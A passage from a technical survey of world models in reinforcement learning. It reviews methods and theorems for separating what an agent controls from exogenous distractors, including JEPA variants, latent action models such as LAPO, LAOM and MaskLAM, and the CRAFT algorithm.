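- SIGReg keeps the whole code from collapsing.

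The agent plans with $y^c$ only. These are the success rates without rectangles and with two of them, where all models trained on images of the same kind as in the test:

| Task | LeWM, none | Sensorimotor, none | CF-JEPA, none | LeWM, two | Sensorimotor, two | CF-JEPA, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% | 66% | 61% | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | 96% | 83% | 78% | 1% | 86% | 87% |
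| Cube | 74% | 84% | 81% | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| TwoRoom | 87% | 99% | 95% | 33% | 98% | 95% |

The inverse loss accounts for most of the robustness, since the sensorimotor model did worse only on Reacher, where the arm is thin and fills little of the image. The separate blocks mattered more as rectangles were added to the scene. With 64 rectangles on Push-T, the sensorimotor model succeeded in 27% of trials and CF-JEPA in 57%. With 32 on TwoRoom, the rates were 46% and 82%. On a simulated robot arm controlled joint by joint, with 16 rectangles, the sensorimotor model came within 2 cm of the goal in 22% of trials and CF-JEPA in 35%, though CF-JEPA's results varied considerably between training runs.

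The comparison doesn't show that the division into blocks caused the improvement. CF-JEPA also has SIGReg, which the sensorimotor model lacks, and Byrd and colleagues did not test SIGReg and the inverse loss together without the blocks. They also kept the sensorimotor model's original values of $\lambda$, which had been chosen without distractors. Reacher is sensitive to $\lambda$, so a different value might have prevented some of the collapse.

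The second block, $y^u$, can do harm when the scene has no exogenous features. CF-JEPA did better on Push-T with rectangles than without them. Byrd and colleagues suggest that SIGReg forces both $y^c$ and $y^u$ to vary, so without exogenous features $y^u$ fills up with information about the T-shaped block that the planner then lacks. In support of this, they could read the T-shaped block's position and angle more accurately from $y^c$ in the model trained with rectangles. That model also kept its 87% success rate when they removed the rectangles at test time. Adding artificial distractors to the training images may therefore help even for a clean scene, although the evidence comes from one task.

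### Subtracting what all actions share

Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, leave the encoder free to store distractors and keep them out of one part of the forward model instead. Their model, AD-JEPA, predicts the next code as

$$\hat y_{t+1} = b(y_t) + \bigl[\Delta(y_t, a_t) - \bar\Delta(y_t)\bigr],$$

where $b$ predicts how the scene changes regardless of the action, $\Delta$ adds the effect of the action, and $\bar\Delta(y_t)$ is the average of $\Delta(y_t, a)$ over the possible actions.

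Suppose the cart can wait or drive one metre, while a cloud drifts three metres in either case. If $\Delta$ contains both movements, it equals $(0, 3)$ for waiting and $(1, 3)$ for driving. The average is $(0.5, 3)$, so the term in brackets is $(-0.5, 0)$ for waiting and $(0.5, 0)$ for driving. The cloud's movement cancels, and the difference between the two actions remains. Anything that enters $\Delta$ identically for every action cancels exactly in this way, even in an untrained network. For continuous actions, AD-JEPA averages over 16 sampled actions, and the cancellation is still exact because the shared part is the same in each sample.

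Li and colleagues tested this with four kinds of distractor, and measured how well a linear readout of the action term could predict the agent's own movement:

- In a grid world with up to 60 extra cells that switched on and off independently of the agent, the readout had an $R^2$ of 0.69 with all 60 cells. Without the subtraction it was zero.
- In three control tasks with 16 patches moving across the image, $R^2$ was between 0.25 and 0.53, against at most 0.13 without the subtraction.
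- In the Atari game *Freeway*, where the agent crosses ten lanes of traffic, $R^2$ was between 0.80 and 0.88 for the agent's movement and zero for the traffic. Knowing only which action the agent took already gives 0.68 to 0.81, so the term contains only a little more than the action itself.
- In two existing world models trained on control tasks with video playing in the background, the uncorrected action effects had an $R^2$ close to zero. Subtracting the average raised it to between 0.19 and 0.52, without any retraining.

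The last result means the subtraction can serve as an easy check on a model that someone else has trained. Its value for control is less certain. In the grid world, an agent that planned with AD-JEPA reached its goal in 92% to 93% of trials with 10 to 60 extra cells, while one with an ordinary forward model fell to 57%. But Li and colleagues attribute this gain to having separate terms for the scene and the action, not to the subtraction. An attempt to reproduce the gain on the control tasks failed.

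When they made the extra cells move with the agent's actions, the readout fell to zero and planning got worse in every version of the model. Such cells are controllable but irrelevant, like the cart's shadow. Observations and actions provide no basis for discarding them, so this failure reflects a limit of reward-free learning as well as of AD-JEPA.

The same experiments show that prediction loss alone is an unreliable way to choose a model. With 30 or more extra cells in the grid world, the predictions for different actions became almost identical, even in AD-JEPA, while the prediction loss kept improving. In 17 of 36 runs on *Freeway*, the version with the lowest validation loss had stopped responding to actions.

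### When little of the image moves

A forward model can also fail to represent the agent even when the background is still. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, built a task called SLIM, in which a small disc pushes one of several small objects to a coloured zone. LeWM solved Push-T in 98% of trials but SLIM in 3 of 1,200. Random actions change 0.37% of the image per prediction step on SLIM and 0.64% on Push-T. When little of the image changes, the model can predict the next code well even if the encoder leaves out the disc and the objects. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because it requires the codes to vary but not to vary with the disc or the objects.

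The repair adds an inverse loss and keeps SIGReg. One small network predicts the action from two consecutive codes, and also from the current code and the forward model's prediction of the next. Success rose from 0.3% to 34.8%. This average covers four levels of difficulty, and most of it comes from the easiest:

| Level | LeWM | With the inverse loss | Best policy that ignores the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
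| Easy (move the disc only) | 0.7% | 99.0% | 12% |
| Medium | 0.0% | 24.3% | 20% |
| Hard | 0.3% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Very hard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

At the medium level, always moving in one well-chosen direction did almost as well, so the evidence of goal-directed pushing comes mainly from the hard level. The inverse loss therefore restored the agent's own position much more reliably than its ability to move other things.

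The repair works because it forces the encoder to store information about the true action, rather than because it adds a network. In control experiments, applying the inverse loss only to pairs of real codes, which trains the encoder, gave 29.8% success, while applying it only to predicted codes gave 1%. Shuffling the actions, so that the network had to predict the wrong ones, left success at 0.2%.

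Strohm and colleagues also varied how much of the image responds to actions. Doubling the size of the objects made no difference, because the disc still rarely moved them. With lighter objects and a larger, faster disc, the share of the image that changed rose to 1.65%, and LeWM succeeded in 53% of trials without an inverse loss.

One proposed test needs no access to the environment. The forward model predicts the results of many random actions from the same latent code, and the test divides the variance of these predictions by their average squared distance from that code. All the models that scored below about 0.05 failed to plan, but many that scored higher also planned poorly.

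SLIM's "distractors" are spare objects and a second zone, not a moving background. The agent can push the spare objects, so they are controllable and irrelevant, and an encoder that follows controllability should keep them. The four designs have therefore faced quite different challenges:

| Design | Where it separates features | Distractors in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor world model | In the encoder, through the loss | A randomly moving dot, and random rotation of a triangle |
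| CF-JEPA | In two blocks of the code | Coloured rectangles sliding along the image's edges |
| AD-JEPA | In the action term of the forward model | Switching grid cells, moving patches, game traffic, background video |
| LeWM with an inverse loss | In the encoder, through the loss | Spare objects and zones, with no moving background |

### What a linear theory can guarantee

For continuous systems, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove when a JEPA recovers the latent state and the effects of actions. The images may be any invertible function of the latent state $z$, but the state itself must follow a linear rule,

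$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is random Gaussian noise. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the scale is such that $z$ has variance 1 in every direction. The encoder must produce codes with the same Gaussian distribution, which is what SIGReg aims for, and it trains on the forward loss alone.

Let $R$ be the covariance of $Az_t + Ba_t$, the predictable part of the next state. The theorem has two main conditions:

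$$\lambda_{\min}(R) > \lambda_{\max}(R)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\min}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(a_t \mid z_t)]\bigr) > 0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are a matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Every encoder and forward model that minimise the loss then satisfy

$$\phi(x_t) = Q z_t, \qquad g(y, a) = QAQ^\top y + QB\,a,$$

for some rotation or reflection $Q$.

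To illustrate the first condition, let the state consist of the cart's position $p$ and the cloudiness $c$, with

$$p' = 0.6\,p + 0.6\,a + \text{noise}, \qquad c' = 0.8\,c + \text{noise},$$

and let the action be an independent Gaussian variable with variance 1. The predictable share of the variance is $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$ for the position and 0.64 for the cloudiness. A curved function of the position, such as its square, is at most $0.72^2 \approx 0.52$ predictable. Both true variables are easier to predict than any such function, so the best encoder stores them and no curved version of either. If the cloudiness were only 40% predictable, the theorem would not apply, and it never applies to camera grain, which is unpredictable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations the errors changed gradually across the boundary.

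The second condition requires the actions to vary even when the state is the same. If the driver always chooses $a = Kz$ for some fixed matrix $K$, the recordings determine only the combination $A + BK$. The model can predict the driver's trips perfectly and still be wrong about any other action. A little variation is enough for exact recovery with unlimited data, but when the variation is small, small errors on the recorded actions can become much larger on other actions. Zhang and colleagues show that if the random part of the action has standard deviation $\sigma$, a model with average squared error $\delta$ on the recorded actions can have an error of $\delta/\sigma^2$ on a wider range of actions, which is 100 times as large when $\sigma = 0.1$. In their simulations, planning improved sharply as the actions became more varied.

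The theorem recovers the whole latent state, clouds included, and the unknown rotation can mix its parts. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the codes

$$y_1 = \frac{p - c}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Increasing the action by 1 raises both $y_1$ and $y_2$ by about 0.42, so neither coordinate is purely exogenous. But actions don't affect their difference, $y_2 - y_1 = \sqrt2\,c$, at any later step. In a linear model, a standard calculation from control theory finds all such combinations from the learned $QAQ^\top$ and $QB$. Controllable and exogenous features can therefore still be separated despite the rotation, although this takes an extra step after training.

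LeWM, whose loss resembles the one in the theorem, failed with two sliding rectangles. The theorem requires each image to determine the full state, but a single image does not show how fast a rectangle is moving, so this failure does not contradict the theorem. The failure suggests that ordinary video will often violate the theorem's assumptions.

### Recovering individual controllable variables

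In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) remove the unknown rotation with a different theorem. They assume that the agent has a finite set of actions, including one that does nothing, and that the other actions typically affect only a few variables at a time. They also assume that the latent state is continuous and that the images are a smooth, invertible function of it.

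Suppose one action brightens the cart's lamp, while the cart's position changes just as it would if the agent did nothing. Compare the probability of the next image under the two actions:

$$\frac{T(x' \mid x, \text{brighten})}{T(x' \mid x, \text{nothing})} = \frac{T(\text{brightness}' \mid z, \text{brighten})}{T(\text{brightness}' \mid z, \text{nothing})}.$$

The position's probability is the same in both cases, so it cancels, as does the term that describes how states become images. The ratio therefore depends on the next state only through the lamp's brightness. If the encoder mixed brightness with position, the model would need both of the encoder's coordinates to express this ratio. If each action's ratio depends on only one coordinate, the encoder must keep brightness and position separate.

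The theorem states that each learned variable is then an invertible function of one true variable, provided that each variable is affected by at least one action and the model has learned the transition probabilities accurately. The trained model must meet the requirement that each ratio depend on only one coordinate. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that their training loss encourages this, but they don't prove it.

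The method separated the variables better than earlier methods on images from three grid-based games. In the hardest game, where the agent must find a key and open a door, the average $R^2$ between learned and true variables was 0.57. Removing the loss that compares actions with doing nothing reduced it to 0.51. That drop is within the variation between runs, so this experiment gives little support to the central idea. The method also failed to recover the door's vertical position. The agent can't move the door, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will recover its position, but the agent needs to know where the door is to open it.

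### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Another use of the null action separates what an action does immediately from what the environment does afterwards. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, divide each transition into two stages:

$$\tilde s = p_{\text{act}}(s, a), \qquad s' = p_{\text{env}}(\tilde s).$$

The intermediate state $\tilde s$ does not appear in the data, and without a further condition it could be almost anything. For example, the first stage could model the whole transition while the second leaves its input unchanged. The method therefore requires the null action $a_0$ to leave the state unchanged, that is, $p_{\text{act}}(s, a_0) = s$.

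Suppose a cart at position 10 has velocity 2. If the agent does nothing, the cart is at position 12 one step later, still with velocity 2. Enough such transitions show that the environment adds the velocity to the position. If the agent instead accelerates from the same state, the cart arrives at position 13 with velocity 3. Running the environment's rule backwards gives an intermediate state with position 10 and velocity 3, so the action changed only the velocity.

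Liang and colleagues prove that this exactly recovers the intermediate state if the environment's rule is smooth and invertible and null-action data cover the same next states. The method represents random effects of the action with an additional hidden part of the intermediate state. The variables in this part can be recovered, except for their order and scale, if their distribution varies enough between situations.

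In a test with a simulated oscillator, the average squared error in the intermediate state was 4.04 when the data contained no null actions and 0.011 when 40% of the actions were null. The error in predicting the next state hardly changed, so the usual measure of a forward model's quality would not have revealed the mistake. This was a single training run on a system with only two variables.

The method takes measured positions and velocities as input, not images, so it would need an encoder to work with a camera. It also separates the stages of a transition rather than the parts of a state. In the example, the cart's position belongs to the environment's stage but is still controllable, because the new velocity changes it a moment later.

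## Learning from video when actions are not recorded

The methods in the last three sections need recorded actions, but most video doesn't include them. A recording of a computer game, for example, shows the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Misra and colleagues (2024) asked when such recordings are enough to find the state that an agent controls. In their setting, an algorithm learns an encoder from videos alone and then freezes it. An agent that can act and receive rewards then learns a task with only the encoder's codes as observations.

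### When video is enough

Misra and colleagues analysed two training tasks. Forward modelling predicts the image $k$ steps ahead from the current code. Temporal contrastive learning tells pairs of images from the same video apart from made-up pairs. Both provably recover the latent state if the only noise is independent at each time step, like camera grain. For forward modelling, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that the encoder mislabels an image of any given state is at most

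$$\frac{4S^3H^2}{\eta^2\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|\,|\Phi|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of videos and $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate forward models. As before, $S$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of time steps, and $\Phi$ is the set of candidate encoders. The people in the videos must ignore the noise. For each state that an agent can reach at a given time step, at least a share $\eta$ of the images from that step must show that state.

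The margin $\beta$ is the smallest difference between the futures of any two different states in the videos. It can be zero even when the states differ in something the agent controls. If the cart's driver picks a new lamp colour at random at every step, the current colour doesn't help predict later images, so a forward model can merge all three colours without predicting any worse. In that case $\beta$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

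The same bound holds for contrastive learning, but with a different margin, which is never larger than $\beta$, and a different set of models, which is usually simpler because telling pairs apart is easier than predicting an image. In both cases, the number of episodes the agent later needs to learn a task does not depend on $|\Phi|$, because the encoder has already been chosen using the videos.

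### One controlled maze among many

Exogenous features that evolve over time change the result completely. Take any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and any algorithm that learns from video an encoder with at most

$$2^{\frac{1}{4\varepsilon}-1}$$

codes. Misra and colleagues prove that there is an environment in which every agent that sees only these codes falls short of the best possible reward by more than $\varepsilon$. This holds for any number of videos and any amount of later practice. With recorded actions or a chance to act, an algorithm such as PPE can learn the same environments efficiently.

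For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the limit is 16 codes, and for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is about 16.8 million. The endogenous part of these environments has two states at each step.

Misra and colleagues explain the idea with an image of $N \times N$ identical mazes, and the agent controls one of them. The proof uses a very small version in which each maze holds a token at position 0 or 1. The agent names a position. If its token is there, the token ends up at 1, and otherwise it ends up at 0. The agent earns a reward of 1 when its token ends up at 1, so it has to know where its token is.

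In the videos, the player names position 0 a third of the time, so the token they control changes position with probability 1/3. Every other token changes position on its own with the same probability. The videos therefore look the same whichever maze the player controls, and the algorithm has to choose its encoder without knowing which maze will matter.

Nine mazes have $2^9 = 512$ possible arrangements. If the encoder has 256 codes, a guess of the whole arrangement from the code is right at most half the time, so on average it misplaces at least half a token. So for at least one of the nine mazes, even the best guess is wrong at least 1/18 of the time. An agent that controls that maze loses at least 1/18 of the reward, or about 0.056. With $d$ mazes and $2^{d-1}$ codes, the same argument gives a loss of at least $1/(2d)$, and setting $d = 1/(4\varepsilon)$ proves the theorem.

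The loss is much larger for a compact encoder with only two codes, as many as the controlled maze needs. The best such encoder for nine mazes stores whether most tokens are at 1, and it identifies the right position only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The theorem depends on the encoder being frozen. Once the agent starts to act, it can easily find out which maze it controls, but the encoder has already discarded the information it needs. Training the encoder further at that point would solve the problem. The exponential growth also applies only to a list of separate codes. A vector with one coordinate per maze needs only nine coordinates, and an agent could learn from rewards which one to use. But video still cannot, in general, provide a representation that already leaves out the other eight mazes.

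### What each training task prefers

The lower bound is a worst case, and Misra and colleagues suggest that video alone may suffice when the endogenous state helps predict the next image more than any other information of the same size. In a crowded street, for example, a small encoder would lack the capacity to memorise every passer-by, while storing the agent's own position would immediately improve its predictions.

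Another of their examples shows that forward modelling and contrastive learning differ here. An endogenous bit and an exogenous bit both flip at every step. Each image shows both bits and $m$ noisy copies of them, each correct 80% of the time. Of these copies, $l$ are of the exogenous bit and $m - l$ are of the endogenous bit. The encoder can store only one of the two original bits.

The contrastive loss is the same for both choices, whatever $l$ is, because either bit identifies real pairs equally well. For forward modelling, the extra loss compared with a perfect prediction is

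$$\ln 2 + 0.193\,l \quad\text{or}\quad \ln 2 + 0.193\,(m-l),$$

depending on whether the encoder stores the endogenous or the exogenous bit. With $m = 10$ and $l = 3$ these are about 1.27 and 2.04, so forward modelling stores the endogenous bit. With $l = 7$ it stores the wrong one. Forward modelling thus favours whatever accounts for more of the image, which helps when the agent is large and the distractors are small.

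The experiments, from 2024, fit this account. They used two versions of the shooting game ViZDoom and a grid world in which the agent looks for a key. Ten coloured diamonds, laid over the image, started in random places and then followed fixed paths. Agents trained with PPO on frozen encoders from either method learned the tasks when there were no diamonds. When the diamonds were added, contrastive learning failed completely. Forward modelling still worked, though much less well in the grid world, and its performance fell as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. It fell only a little when the diamonds jumped to new random places in every frame.

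ACRO, which trained on recorded actions, did best throughout. Autoencoders did well in ViZDoom but not in the grid world, even when it had no diamonds. Each result averages only three training runs, but the gap between contrastive learning and ACRO is too large for the small number of runs to matter much.

### Latent actions

Another approach tries to reconstruct the missing actions. A latent action model infers a code $z_t$ from two consecutive frames and uses it in place of the action. In LAPO, a widely used version from 2023, an inverse model and a forward model train together:

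$$z_t = h(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = f(o_t, z_t), \qquad L = \mathbb E\,\|\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1}\|^2.$$

The inverse model $h$ receives the next frame as input, but the forward model $f$ does not. The latent $z_t$ that $h$ passes to $f$ is too small to hold the whole frame, so it has to summarise what changed. If the agent causes nearly all the change, the best summary is its action. A policy then learns to imitate the latent actions in the videos, and a small decoder trained on a few labelled recordings converts latent actions into real ones.

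A problem arises when things other than the cart also change between frames. Suppose that $z_t$ is a single number, that the cart's movement contributes a variance of 1 to the change between frames, and that wind-blown clouds contribute 4. If $z_t$ records the cart, an error of 4 remains. If it records the clouds, an error of only 1 remains, so training makes the "action" describe the clouds instead of the cart.

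Only unpredictable change matters in this way. If the forward model can predict a cloud's next position from the current observation, it doesn't need that information from $z_t$.

### Labelling 2.5% of the actions

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much distractors harm latent action learning on four simulated control tasks. The distractors were videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing colours on the agent's body. They call these "action-correlated", which is a loose name, since none of them responds to the agent. Each task had 5,000 recordings, and they scored each method relative to an agent that imitated the true actions in all 5,000.

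LAPO did worse than simply imitating the few labelled recordings and ignoring the rest. Nikulin and colleagues then changed it step by step into a model they call LAOM, and checked how well a linear readout could recover the true action from $z_t$:

- They removed the quantisation that had limited $z_t$ to a list of codes. This helped greatly without distractors and hardly at all with them.
- They inferred $z_t$ from frames up to ten steps apart, which doubled the quality of the readout.
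- They enlarged $z_t$ from 128 to 8,192 numbers, for a further factor of 2.5.
- They predicted the next frame's representation instead of its pixels, and added random shifts and rotations of the images to keep training stable.

Together these changes made the readout eight times better but at most doubled the agent's performance, which remained only slightly above that of imitating the labelled recordings. The larger code helps explain the gap, because its 8,192 numbers can hold the true action alongside everything else that changed, and a policy that imitates the code has to imitate all of it.

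Using the labels earlier helped most. The final decoder already needs some labelled recordings, so Nikulin and colleagues also trained $z_t$ to predict the true actions in them. With 128 labelled recordings, about 2.5% of the data, the average score rose to 0.44. The labels also made small codes usable. Shrinking $z_t$ to 64 numbers reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them.

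Two results make this method less promising. When the unlabelled videos showed three of the simulated bodies and the action labels came from the fourth, the version trained with labels did no better than imitation learning from the labelled data alone. This is discouraging for plans to train robots on videos of people. Nikulin and colleagues also trained a decoder to redraw the scene from LAOM's image representations, and it reproduced the background video clearly, whether or not LAOM had used labels. The decoder did not reproduce the background from the representations of a multi-step inverse model trained on true actions. Latent action learning may therefore yield usable actions while its encoder still stores the background video.

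The unlabelled results are also somewhat optimistic, because Nikulin and colleagues tuned every latent action model by comparing its codes with the true actions, which unlabelled video does not include.

### How the next frame leaks into the latent action

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) explains these results with a linear model. It splits the change between two frames into a part $q$ that the action causes and a part $\epsilon$ that comes from the exogenous state:

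$$o_{t+1} = o_t + q + \epsilon.$$

The forward model can infer the current exogenous state from $o_t$, but the next one appears only in $o_{t+1}$, which only the inverse model receives. Any information about the next exogenous state must therefore reach the forward model through $z_t$. The paper proves that if $\epsilon$ varies in every direction of the observation space, every latent action that minimises the loss contains information about the next exogenous state. Because this is true at the minimum of the loss, more data or better optimisation cannot remove that information.

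A test on real robot footage showed the leak. The researchers used LAPA, a latent action model for robots, and paired videos of different-looking robots performing the same movement. They inferred $z_t$ from a current frame of one robot and a next frame of the other, then used the forward model to predict the next frame from the first robot's current frame. The predicted image resembled the second robot. It matched the first robot's correct next frame 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, but matched the second robot's next frame only 1.9 decibels worse than is normal for that robot.

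This shows that $z_t$ can carry the appearance of the next frame. It is weaker evidence about ordinary video, because a robot does not normally change into a different robot between frames, and a model can hardly account for such a change without storing it in $z_t$. The paper's simulations provide some of the missing evidence. In them, the more often the exogenous state switched, the more $z_t$ varied with it and the less information $z_t$ contained about the action.

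The strength of the interference is the product of two factors, namely how often the exogenous state changes and how strongly the observation reacts when it does. Users cannot alter the first but can reduce the second, for example by replacing pixels with the output of a pretrained image encoder that responds mainly to objects. The paper also analyses two additions to the loss:

- **A stable target.** The model predicts from $z_t$ something that is the same whatever the background does, such as the true action or the optical flow, which is the estimated motion of each pixel. A small prediction error then bounds how much the predicted part of $z_t$ can vary with the background.
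- **A second view.** The model infers $z_t$ from one recording of a movement and uses it to predict the next frame in another recording of the same movement, with a different background or camera angle. Changes that occur in only one recording no longer help.

The guarantee for a stable target covers all of $z_t$ only if the target has at least as many dimensions as $z_t$. A robot's action might have six dimensions, while LAOM's code has 8,192, so nearly all of that code could still describe the background. Optical flow has more dimensions than an action, but it is a stable target only if it excludes the background's own motion.

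### Masks in place of action labels

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, avoid action labels by telling the model which pixels belong to the agent. In their method, MaskLAM, a user draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a pretrained segmentation model, then follows the agent through the video. This gives a mask $M_{t+1}$ that is 1 on the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The loss counts errors only inside the mask:

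$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{\|M_{t+1}\|_1}\,\bigl\|M_{t+1} \odot (\hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1})\bigr\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Storing the clouds in $z_t$ can no longer reduce the loss, as long as they do not alter the agent's own pixels.

The box shows which of the nine mazes matters, information that the video lacks, so MaskLAM does not contradict the lower bound.

Fechner and colleagues compared MaskLAM with LAPO, LAOM trained on 128,000 action labels, LAPO-Slots, and LAOF. LAPO-Slots divides the image into objects, and LAOF predicts optical flow within a mask. The table gives results on four control tasks and ten robot-arm tasks, all with distractors. The readout error measures how badly a linear readout recovers the true action, and the scores are relative to those of the expert that made the recordings.

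| Method | Control: readout error | Control: score | Robot arm: readout error | Robot arm: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 8% | 0.31 | 64% |
| LAPO-Slots | 0.66 | 5% | 0.25 | 83% |
| LAOF | 0.51 | 9% | 0.45 | 58% |
| MaskLAM | 0.23 | 36% | 0.09 | 83% |
| LAOM with labels | 0.22 | 57% | 0.14 | 78% |

Among the methods without action labels, MaskLAM is clearly the best on the control tasks. On the robot-arm tasks it has by far the lowest readout error, but LAPO-Slots matches its score. LAOM with labels also scores much higher than MaskLAM on the control tasks, although their readout errors are nearly the same. Readout error is evidently a poor guide to how well an agent will perform. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained on true actions work better when the agent drifts into situations the recordings do not cover.

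The masks do not need to be accurate. When they were shrunk or expanded by up to three pixels, the readout error was still lower than that of every other method without action labels. Hiding up to 75% of the agent hardly raised the error.

A mask of the agent's body does not cover everything the agent controls. If the cart pushes a crate, the crate's pixels lie outside the mask, and the loss trains $z_t$ to encode them only through their effect on the cart. MaskLAM leaves the crate in the input images, which Fechner and colleagues argue is better than blacking out everything except the agent. Their comparison found no difference between the two, probably because the agents in these tasks mostly move under their own power.

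### Two drivers at a junction

Labels and masks both add information from outside the video. Videos of drivers with different habits can partly replace recorded actions. In 2025, Levine and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called CRAFT, which they introduce with an example that has only two states to tell apart.

Suppose a cart starts at a junction and turns into either the left or the right street. Driver A turns left 80% of the time and driver B 30% of the time. We have equally many videos of each driver, with no record of the steering. We train a classifier to guess from the second frame alone who was driving.

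Let $x$ be a frame from the left street. Both drivers see the same clouds with the same frequencies, so the probability $q(x \mid \text{left})$ of this particular image does not depend on the driver. It cancels:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{0.8\,q(x \mid \text{left})}{0.8\,q(x \mid \text{left}) + 0.3\,q(x \mid \text{left})} = \frac{0.8}{1.1} \approx 0.73.$$

For a frame from the right street, the probability that the driver is A is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) \approx 0.22$. The best classifier therefore answers "A" for every frame from the left street and "B" for every frame from the right. It names the driver correctly only 75% of the time, but it encodes the cart's state without error.

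Any other classifier does worse. If it mistakes the street in a fraction $w$ of the images from each street, it names the driver correctly with probability $0.75 - 0.5w$. A classifier that uses only the clouds names the right driver half the time.

The 0.5 in this formula is the difference between how often the two drivers turn left, and the number of videos needed scales with the inverse square of that difference. If driver B turned left 75% of the time, the difference would be 0.05 and the method would need about 100 times as many videos, and if both drivers turned left equally often, it would learn nothing.

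### From one junction to a whole route

Repeating this procedure at every junction runs into trouble. The first classifier makes a few mistakes, and those mistakes may depend on the clouds. They then contaminate the data for the next classifier. Levine and colleagues show that one step can multiply the share of errors by nearly $1/0.5 = 2$ in an example like this one, which could mean a factor of about 1,000 after ten steps. They do not prove that this happens in practice, but they designed CRAFT to avoid it:

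1. For each time step, train a model on pairs of consecutive frames to estimate the log-odds that driver A made the recording. At the junction these are $\ln(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$ for left and $\ln(0.2/0.7) \approx -1.25$ for right.
2. Start from the known first state. The pairs that leave it form clusters with different log-odds, and each cluster is one possible next state.
3. For each state found so far, look only at the recordings that pass through it, and use the clusters in their next pair of frames to find the states that follow.
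4. If no classifier can tell the images of two newly found states apart, merge them.
5. At the end, train an encoder for each time step on the sorted images.

All the models in the first step train on the original data, so errors in one model don't carry over to the others. The number of wrongly sorted recordings then grows only in proportion to the length of the route.

CRAFT's guarantee requires several assumptions. Every recording starts in the same endogenous state, actions have deterministic effects, and the drivers ignore the exogenous features. Every possible transition between endogenous states occurs often enough, and neither driver is responsible for nearly all of its occurrences. At every state, for any two possible next states, the odds of one against the other must differ between the drivers by at least a factor $e^\alpha$. At the junction, the odds of left against right are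 4 to 1 for one driver and 3 to 7 for the other, which is a factor of about 9. The required number of recordings does not depend on the number of exogenous states, but it grows with $1/\alpha^4$ as $\alpha$ becomes small.

Levine and colleagues concede that two drivers are unlikely to differ at every state, and suggest using more drivers so that at least one pair differs at each state.

The experiment is a small simulation with 128-bit observations and 30 time steps. One bit is the controllable state. Each of the other bits matches the state when an exogenous bit is 0 and is reversed when the exogenous bit is 1. Agent A sets the state at random, and agent B leaves it unchanged 75% of the time. The encoder has to pick the right bit at each step. The table gives the average accuracy of the encoders over 20 runs.

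| Method | 500 videos per agent | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 86.4% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Guess the agent from single images | 67.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Guess the agent from pairs of images | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

Learning from single images fails because after a few steps both agents are in each state half the time and differ only in how they move. Learning from pairs of images also fails, because the learner can't distinguish "lamp on" from "lamp matches blinker". One exogenous bit stays fixed for the whole video, so a bit that combines it with the state changes exactly when the state does and is equally informative about the agent's habits. CRAFT avoids these failures by following each recording forward from a known starting state.

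This is a fair test of the principle, but it provides little evidence about camera images because the encoder only had to choose one bit from a list.

### Recovering the actions themselves

While CRAFT recovers states, Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, asks when one can recover the hidden actions and their effects. His example is a television that changes channel, either because it is broken or because somebody is using the remote control. One cannot tell which from a single viewer's video, but one can from differences between viewers if they affect the television only through the remote control.

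For a given observation $o$, the probability of the next observation in the videos of demonstrator $e$ is a mixture over the hidden actions:

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\,\pi_e(a \mid o).$$

Writing this as a matrix product $P = T\Pi$, the videos determine $P$, and the task is to find the effects of the actions, $T$, and the demonstrators' habits, $\Pi$. The junction shows why this is hard even with two drivers. In each matrix below, the columns of $P$ and $\Pi$ stand for drivers A and B:

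$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.875&0.25\\0.125&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first explanation the steering always works, while in the second it fails 10% of the time and the drivers have stronger preferences, which offset the failures. CRAFT rules out the second by assuming that actions have deterministic effects.

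Schur instead chooses the explanation in which the actions' effects differ least, by minimising $\det(T^\top T)$. He proves that this recovers the true actions, up to their numbering, if no action's effect is a mixture of the others' and the demonstrators' habits are sufficiently scattered. This second, geometric condition requires that, for every action, some demonstrators never take it in that situation. With two actions, for example, one driver must always turn left and another must always turn right.

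Drivers A and B do not meet this condition, so the method would give the wrong answer. The smallest determinant belongs to $T = P$, under which each driver always chooses the same action and the steering is unreliable. If the steering in fact always works, the method has wrongly attributed the randomness in the drivers' choices to the road.

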